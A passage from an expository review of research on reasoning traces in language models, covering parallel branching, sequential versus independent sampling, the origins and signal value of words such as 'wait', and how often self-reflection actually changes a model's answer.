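*L* is the length of the longest path from start to finish, counting only the longest branch in each parallel region. *S* and *T* are the shares of text in subtasks and trials. All three are measured relative to an average. *A* is a capped bonus that grows with the share of text outside the longest path, and the constants α, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each goal. A model gains nothing from branching if its answer is wrong.

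Parason's advertised speed-up of about 1.7 is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path. This ratio can rise because the model writes more text in its branches, even if the user's wait is no shorter. The ratio rose from 1.27 with supervised training alone to 1.71 with a reward for trials and no penalty for length, but the longest path also grew, from about 14,100 to 15,700 tokens. Accuracy on the same three tests rose from 78.3% to 80.4%.

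The gain from running branches together was somewhat smaller when measured in seconds. On 30 competition problems, this approach cut the average time from 304 to 188 seconds for the easy ones and from 716 to 487 seconds for the hard ones, speed-ups of about 1.6 and 1.5 times. All these results are for models with 8 billion parameters working on mathematics.

An output with isolated branches is no longer strictly one stream of text, because the tokens in one branch don't depend on those in another. If *s* is the shared text before a parallel block, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are isolated branches and *c* is the continuation, the probability becomes

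p(*b*₁, *b*₂, *c* | *s*) = p(*b*₁ | *s*) × p(*b*₂ | *s*) × p(*c* | *s*, *b*₁, *b*₂)

In one stream, the second factor would be p(*b*₂ | *s*, *b*₁). Software has to print the branches in some order, but a "wait" in the second branch can't be a reaction to a mistake in the first, because the second branch isn't conditioned on the first.

### One long trace or many samples

A model can produce several independent outputs instead of trying several approaches in one, and software then takes the most common answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares this voting with successive attempts, in which the model completes an answer, receives a request such as "Please re-answer" and tries again with one or all of its earlier answers in view. This is only an indirect test of attempts within a trace, because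 there the model also sees all of its earlier reasoning.

Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, voting among independent answers worked better than making the same number of attempts in succession. Independent attempts also did better on a set of 167 programming tasks, where software chose the program that passed the most tests. They then examined three possible reasons for the difference.

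The first possible explanation was that voting or selection itself made the difference. When they applied the same methods to successive attempts, the gap narrowed in some programming experiments but didn't close. A gap remained even with a perfect judge that picked a right answer whenever one was available, so the successive attempts produced fewer right answers to choose from.

They also tested whether the longer context alone was the cause, and found that it was not. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming tasks normally and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the question.

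Gu and colleagues favour the explanation that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. Successive answers resembled each other more than independent ones did, and their traces became much shorter. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth attempts and arrived at 147 both times, when the correct answer was 735. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns typical of copying, in which the model attended to matching passages in earlier answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove that copying caused the gap.

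When the models received error messages from all the tests, including those normally hidden, successive attempts worked as well as independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but still worked less well for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model checking its own work within a trace usually doesn't get these messages.

Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, but the independent attempts probably used more tokens because the successive ones had shorter traces. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) used equal token budgets and found the opposite, with successive attempts beating a vote among independent ones in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open-weight models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where six successive attempts scored 76.7% and a vote among six independent ones scored 30.0%.

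The most likely reason for the conflict is that Sharma and Chopra allowed only 4,096 tokens per attempt. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, DeepSeek-R1 used more than twice that many per problem. An independent attempt that runs out of tokens may have no answer for the vote, but a successive attempt can continue unfinished work. So Sharma and Chopra's result may reflect the benefit of a longer run more than the benefit of seeing earlier answers.

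Training can also make longer runs more useful. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model trained to alternate between reasoning and summarising. On hard mathematics problems, one run of 256,000 tokens was significantly more accurate than a vote among 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) directly tested search within one trace by training small models from scratch on two puzzles, Sudoku and Countdown. In Countdown, the player combines numbers to reach a target. Some models learned from the full record of a search program, including its dead ends, and searched in a single trace. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, which counted as a success if any attempt was right. With equal computation, independent attempts did better on Countdown and the single trace did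 better on Sudoku.

Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how many consecutive decisions a solution needs. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while their Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells. If each decision were right 95% of the time, a fresh attempt would get three in a row right 86% of the time but 60 in a row only 5% of the time. A model that backtracks can keep the part of the board that is still consistent, whereas an independent attempt starts over.

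The Countdown models that searched had two further disadvantages. They imitated a search program that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and making the models larger didn't help. They also wrote out every step. When Qin and colleagues removed one step from the search records, the model did about as well as the one that made independent attempts.

Reinforcement learning then raised the searching model's accuracy at Countdown to nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from. It also improved the first attempts of the model trained on correct solutions, but that model's attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. This favours searching within a single trace over making separate attempts for models trained with reinforcement learning, though the models tested had at most 144 million parameters and didn't use ordinary language.

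Independent attempts also need a way to choose among them. Qin and colleagues could check a puzzle solution exactly, but for most questions the choice is made by vote, which works best when wrong answers differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, even though they came from separate traces. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help the models about three times as much without reasoning as with it.

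### Different perspectives in one trace

Some traces read like a conversation in which one speaker proposes an idea and another objects to it. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models improve their answers by simulating an exchange between different perspectives. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems, along with step-by-step answers from models without reasoning training.

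Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four "conversational behaviours" in each text: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. Reasoning models showed most of these far more often. After adjusting for length, questions followed by answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in the output of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, and shifts of perspective were 21 points more common.

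These categories overlap heavily with ordinary checking and backtracking. Any move to a different approach counts as a shift of perspective, so each new combination in the 24 puzzle could be one. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict. Higher counts of these behaviours in reasoning models therefore partly reflect that the models check more and try more alternatives.

Gemini also estimated how many speakers a trace seemed to contain, assigned the words to them and rated their personalities. In one chemistry problem it counted five, including a sceptical checker and one that looked for similar reactions. Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true numbers, and it assigned 82% of words correctly in debates between two people and 69% in debates between four. The test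 shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but it can't show that a trace by one model contains several speakers.

The experiments give better evidence that the conversational text affects accuracy. Kim and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, and picked one that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. Steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less, although accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with those linked to conversation than with the others.

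Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work nearly six more times per trace and backtrack more often. Kim and colleagues estimate statistically that these and similar strategies explain only part of the improvement. But the rest includes the effects of everything their counts missed, such as better-chosen trials, so it doesn't have to come from a conversation.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Questions and conflicts became more common, though neither was rewarded. Shifts of perspective increased for about the first 160 training steps, then declined as the model needed fewer changes of approach.

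In another experiment, they first trained models to imitate either a dialogue between several characters or a monologue, then applied reinforcement learning. Both sets of examples used the same problems and had correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy if it had been trained on dialogues and 28% if it had been trained on monologues. Llama 3.2 3B reached 40% and 18% after 150 steps. For Qwen, dialogue training may mostly speed up learning, since even the version without any initial training on examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

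The results make it unlikely that the conversational passages are only a matter of style, at least for small models on this kind of puzzle. But they don't separate the effect of having several voices from the effect of objecting and trying something else. The sample monologue is a straight derivation with no wrong turns, whereas characters in a dialogue have reasons to disagree. A monologue with as many objections and changes of approach would be a fairer comparison. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

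## Where words such as "wait" come from and what they signal

Kim and colleagues saw questions and objections become more common in training, although neither was rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had earlier described a more striking change of this kind, and many people concluded that reinforcement learning had taught a model to reconsider. Later research separates the habit of going back over earlier work from the use of the word "wait", and the two seem to have different origins.

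### The "aha moment"

The report describes R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made it by zero-RL, which means applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, in this case DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces became much longer.

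The "aha moment" is a passage by an intermediate version of the model. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that three experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, also describes a model that spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate.

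Longer outputs could explain much of the rise in the ten-word count, because DeepSeek counted occurrences without dividing by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero and found that R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long. If length grew by a similar factor in DeepSeek's own measurements, the ten words made up no larger a share of the text than before.

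Output length alone explains the rise of "wait" less well, because the word was almost absent at first. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so this change may partly explain the spikes.

Even the growth in length may not reflect more careful reasoning. Liu and colleagues point to a flaw in GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. Training can therefore make wrong answers longer even if the extra text is useless.

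### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base reconsiders its work before any reinforcement learning. In one response, it broke off a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Like the other studies discussed here, they use "self-reflection" broadly, for any passage in which a model re-examines something, whether or not it has already given a candidate answer. Such passages can be rare. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports them in about 0.6% of cases for pretrained Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

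R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its responses with reflection weren't reliably better. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reconsider mainly in attempts that are already going badly.

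*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, examined whether the ability to reflect appears during pretraining. The study tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of tasks. Each prompt contained reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". The model reflected at least once on a mistake from another model in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set, and on a mistake of its own in 154 of 240.

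Requiring only one success per combination is a lenient test, but versions with more pretraining also corrected more of the errors. But the researchers supplied the "Wait," themselves, so their results show what a base model can do after the word, not whether it would write the word unprompted.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning helps some base models much more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown in the same way. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. They then used GPT-4o-mini to label four behaviours in the outputs: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers).

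Before training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. Its improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits caused the difference by first training Llama on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked equally well if they displayed the habits, whereas empty reasoning, or filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%. Further pretraining on mathematics web pages selected for the same habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

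Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this training can only amplify behaviour that already occurs in successful attempts. Their evidence comes from 3-billion-parameter models and mostly from one puzzle, but it fits what Liu and colleagues saw in a far larger base model.

All this concerns self-checking as a behaviour, not the word "wait". A model can double-check a sum without writing "wait", and Liu and colleagues left it out of their word list because it produced too many false positives.

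### Tracing the word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and counted "wait", in every spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They considered the word nearly absent if its rate was below 0.05. The table shows some of their results before and after a stage of training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
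|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitating traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
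| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The main comparison covers 18 zero-RL runs that started from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models, all of which hardly used "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In Kou and colleagues' own runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place.

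Some of the improvement comes from learning the prompt format. The base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, scored 10.8% with one template and 35.8% with another. But even compared with the 35.8% score, the model learned to solve many more problems without learning to write "wait".

The exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after zero-RL it wrote sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe was just under the threshold, at 0.04. When Kou and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter base themselves, the rate rose to 0.08 for a while but ended at 0.03. They suspect that the word was latent in this base, because the later part of Qwen3's pretraining contained more reasoning and synthetic text.

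The count of 17 out of 18 also depends on which runs are included. Kou and colleagues excluded runs if they could not roughly reproduce the published accuracy, a rule they added after some early results came out far too low. Without the rule, the count is 22 out of 23.

Most of the models that use "wait" learned it from training data. OLMo-3's developers released versions from every stage of its training, so it is possible to see when the model picked up the word. The rate was 0.04 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data that included reasoning traces. Similarly, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces began to write "wait" although their base models had not. The fourteenth, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly starts its reconsiderations with "but" and "perhaps".

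Imitation can also remove such words. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions by imitating traces from Kimi K3. Before this training, every Qwen3-8B trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of Kimi K3's traces did, perhaps because Kimi K3 was given the correct product and told to be concise. After training, 13% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained such a phrase, and its accuracy had risen from 1.2% to 31.0%.

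### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

If a base model already writes "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training recipe. In OLMo-3's released zero-RL run, the rate rose from 4.9 to 17.0, then fell to about 12.4. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own recipe, the rate ended at 0.81 times its starting value, while the released run was at 1.58 times at the same step. Kou and colleagues' recipe had no KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. A version with a small penalty gave an unclear result. In OLMo-3 Think, where reinforcement learning followed supervised training, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5.

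Reinforcement learning can even make a model stop using the word. Kou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared almost completely in a second run with a much higher length limit. This matters because nearly half of the outputs in the first run were initially too long to earn a reward, so the word might have disappeared there because the model learned to write less. In the training traces, "Wait," was only a way to open a sentence, which may be why dropping it didn't hurt accuracy.

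The opposite happened in OLMo-3's zero-RL run, where the model began to write "wait" even when it had nothing to reconsider. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in a trace of similar length, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Kou and colleagues' evidence is mostly observational. The models they compare differ in training data and methods as well as in vocabulary, and most of the training histories come from a single run. All the reinforcement learning used English mathematics problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

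R1-Zero is therefore outside the range they tested, since its base model has 685 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' examples show that this base model sometimes wrote "wait", but not how often. R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps, compared with 400 in Kou and colleagues' own runs. The most likely explanation of the "aha moment" is that long training made the model use "wait" far more often, when its base model had used it only rarely, but nobody has shown this directly. Newer models make the question harder to study, because all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens.

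### How strongly "wait" signals an error

A word such as "wait" can still carry information even if a model learned it from its training data. To measure how much, Kou and colleagues prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and the other identical except for a single arithmetic error. They had a model continue both and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate (HR) is the share of continuations with a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share with a marker after a correct step. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, turns these into two quantities:

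d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the marker separates errors from correct steps more sharply. A lower c means that the model writes the marker more readily in both situations. For "wait" alone, OLMo-3 7B gave these results:

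| Version | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct step | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

In the second row, z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) is about −0.66. Their difference, d′, is 1.29, and c is close to 0 because their sum is.

As "wait" became more common, its connection with errors became stronger, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that the connection would disappear. False alarms also increased, but much less than the overall frequency of the word. One reason may be that the test records only whether the word appears, so "Wait, wait, wait" counts once.

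How strongly a "wait" signals an error also depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error. At the final model's rates, "wait" follows about 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones. A "wait" therefore raises the probability that the step before it is wrong from 10% to about 24% (74 of 303), compared with 21% for the base model. If the final model doesn't write "wait" after a step, the probability falls to about 4%. If only 1% of steps contained errors, a "wait" from the final model would raise the probability to just 3%.

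These figures apply to one model and to planted arithmetic errors, not to mistakes the model makes itself. A "wait" can also refer to a problem much earlier in the trace, or to a doubt about the whole approach, and the test would count it as a false alarm.

Adding other markers such as "hmm", "but" and "actually" to the count gave a weaker signal, with a d′ of 1.09 after zero-RL. Reinforcement learning after supervised training changed d′ little on this broader count, raising it from 0.82 to 1.02 in OLMo-3 7B Think and lowering it from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Anyone using "wait" as a warning sign would need to measure its reliability again for each model.

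### Labelling reflection in text

Most researchers want to count instances of reflection rather than a single word. The easiest way is to search for a list of terms, but the results depend on which terms each model tends to use. Liu and colleagues used 15 terms, such as "recheck" and "think again". "Think again" was common in Llama models, while "re-examine" was common in Qwen2.5 and never appeared in the DeepSeek models. A list with only one of these terms would make one model family look more reflective than another.

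Searching for even carefully chosen phrases produces false positives. In one solution, "check again" was part of an instruction to try the next value of *k*. A language model used as a judge makes different mistakes. For example, GPT-4o-mini mislabeled a solution as self-reflection when it only went down the multiples of 4 below 500 until it reached one divisible by 3. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods to filter out each other's false positives, but this also discards reflection that uses none of the listed words.

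The accuracy of a word list can also change with the writer. *Artificial Epanorthosis* tested a detector for corrections of the form "not X, but Y" in Italian. In text by language models, 82% of its hits were real corrections, but in text by people only 17% were. Accuracy can also change between two stages of one model's training. Kou and colleagues had human annotators read samples of "wait" from OLMo-3, and the annotators judged 2 of 27 to be reflective before mid-training and 15 of 27 after it. Because the reflective share changed, the hundredfold rise in the word does not directly measure the rise in reflection, and nearly half of the later samples were judged not reflective.

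Aneesh and colleagues call their list of backtracking phrases "a surface measure" and use it only to compare conditions. This caution is justified, because when they told their chemistry model to consider alternatives, the phrases became 2.4 times as frequent but accuracy did not improve.

Other researchers label whole sentences or passages by their function, as with Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours and Li and colleagues' sentence categories. These schemes can cover reflection in any wording, but a language model usually applies them, and Jia and Mu's results show how much the wording of the model's instructions can matter.

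Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with human annotators. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3, without knowing which came from the base model and which from late in its zero-RL run. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

| Labelled by | Base model | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
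| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revision was much more common in the later model than in the base model according to both the human panel and gpt-oss-20b. Qwen2.5-7B's labels showed it becoming half as common, because Qwen labeled many passages in the base model's text as revisions when the panel did not. Yet its agreement with the panel on individual sentences looked respectable, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. A judge can thus pass an ordinary agreement test and still get the direction of a trend wrong if its mistakes are concentrated in one of the groups. The sample is small, and the panel's figure for the later model could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36%.

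Unreliable labels also left another of Kou and colleagues' experiments without a clear result. They inserted "Wait," after correct steps to test whether the word itself makes a model revise. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the final OLMo-3 model was labelled as revising the step 15 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,", compared with 7 points for the base model. But Qwen2.5-7B detected only 27% of the revisions that the human panel saw in such continuations. An automatic test for changed numbers didn't help either, because another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that the test had flagged.

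Models can also reflect without using any marker. Early in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model commented on its attempts at Countdown, for example noting that 8 × 35 is 280, which was too high. Later it tried combinations until it found the right one, without writing any assessment of them. Counting marker words would suggest that checking had declined, although the model was still rejecting wrong combinations. Phan and colleagues' models even gave correct final answers after errors that they had never corrected in writing.

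*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tries to include such cases by counting every correct answer after misleading reasoning as reflection, which it calls "implicit" if the text never mentions a mistake. This avoids depending on particular words but probably counts too much, because a model that ignores the faulty reasoning and solves the problem from scratch would qualify even if it never detected an error.

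## How often reflection changes the answer

Comparing each answer a model proposes in its trace with the next shows whether the model changed its answer, which counting words such as "wait" does not. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight open-weight reasoning models working on mathematics in *First Try Matters*. They found that the models rarely changed an answer once they had written one down, and that most of what followed only confirmed it.

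### From one candidate answer to the next

The models had from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 3,427 traces for 1,318 problems from five sets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the somewhat easier AMC, MATH-500, and Olympiad Bench.

Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each trace and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that contained a candidate answer. A line also counted if only a trivial step was missing. For example, if a problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a reduced fraction, a line that arrives at 84/126 gives the candidate answer 5, because 84/126 reduces to 2/3 and 2 + 3 = 5. Human annotators checked 426 candidates and accepted 94% of them. This check did not measure how many candidates the model had missed, but the first candidate appeared at similar points in the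 traces when the researchers used a second model and a second set of instructions.

A program then marked each candidate as right or wrong. There are five possible transitions from one candidate to the next, shown here for the product of 17 and 24, which is 408:

| Transition | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 408, then 408 | confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 398, then 398 | confirmatory |
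| Wrong to right | 398, then 408 | corrective |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 398, then 418 | neither |
| Right to wrong | 408, then 398 | neither |

More than 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and corrective ones made up less than 2% in most cases. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a pilot study of four reasoning models, in which over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct.

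A model can fix many of its mistakes even when only 2% of transitions are corrective. Suppose a model writes five candidate answers in each of 100 traces, which makes 400 transitions from one candidate to the next. Its first answer is right in 80 traces, and it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Only 1.25% of the transitions are corrective, but they fix a quarter of the wrong answers and raise accuracy from 80% to 85%.

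### How much accuracy reflection adds

For this reason, the accuracy of first and final answers is more informative than the share of corrective transitions. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. The table shows the results for the largest model and for the model that improved most.

| Problems | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first answer | Final answer | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Final answer |
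|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| AMC | 96.4% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 72.7% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% |
| Average | 89.1% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.7% |

The effect of reflection differed greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On MATH-500, reflection removed about two-thirds of the errors that both models had made in their first answers, but on AIME 2024 it removed almost none. A model may be better at fixing mistakes on problems it is capable of solving, as one would expect from the arithmetic of checking and retrying.

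Some of the gains on MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench may come from how candidates are identified. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas answers in the other two sets can be formulas or lists of solutions. If a model finds one of two solutions and then the other, the first line could count as a wrong candidate and the second as a correction, even though the model never made a mistake.

Reflection uses a lot of tokens for what it adds. Kang and colleagues report that it took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, although the average token counts they list for each model give about 15 to 41%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 7,200 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,100 after it.

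Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. Most of the eight models did write more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. But all eight used more tokens on reflection for AIME 2025. On easy problems, the models seem to repeat the answer more often but in shorter passages.

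### Training on traces with more reflection

If reflection adds so little, it is puzzling that models improve when they learn from traces full of it. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of the collection, cutting every trace after its first candidate answer in one version, after its second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then ended each cut trace and had the model that wrote it give a final answer. This answer differed from the last candidate before the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

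Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were then trained separately on each of the six versions. Each version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

Even so, training on the longest traces worked best. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidates per trace scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain.

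Kang and colleagues suggest that when a model confirms its answer, it often solves the problem in a different way, so a model trained on a long trace learns several methods. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, traces with a lot of reflection are useful for training even if the reflection rarely changes the answer within them.

Training models on examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues had two traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one with a correction and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of correction traces in the training data from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no trend, and accuracy hardly changed.

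Kang and colleagues found a similar effect from reinforcement learning when they compared two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after training. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In the check-and-retry formula, training mostly raised μ, the chance that a draft is right.

### Stopping after the first answer

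If most reflection only confirms an earlier answer, software could save tokens by ending the trace early. Kang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. They trained one small classifier to detect sentences containing a candidate answer and another to predict, from the question alone, whether reflection was likely to help. The software ended the trace at the first candidate answer for most questions, and at the third when the second classifier predicted a benefit.

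The method saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7 to 81.8%. Ending every trace at the first candidate saved 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues describe these losses as modest, but the 2.9-point drop means about a fifth more wrong answers. With more cautious settings, the method saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1 point.

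The loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add for this model, but the two figures differ more on individual sets. On MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, stopping at the first candidate answer cost about 3 points, although reflection had seemed to add 5.2 and 7.6. This fits the suspicion that some apparent corrections only completed an unfinished answer, which a model can still do when forced to answer. On the two AIME sets, stopping cost 4.2 and 5.8 points, much more than reflection had seemed to add. The classifier may sometimes have misclassified an intermediate result as an answer and ended the trace too soon.

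### Checks before the first answer

Comparing candidate answers cannot reveal mistakes that a model catches before it proposes an answer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,800 tokens before its first candidate, enough for many checks, abandoned approaches and corrected calculations. Some first answers may be right only because of these steps. The results therefore show that models seldom change a proposed answer, but not that self-checking as a whole is useless.

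A check can be useful even when it only confirms the answer. A model that is unsure of a draft has to check it to find out whether it is right, and if most drafts are right, most checks will confirm them. Kang and colleagues' counts show whether the answer changed, but not whether the model became more confident in it.

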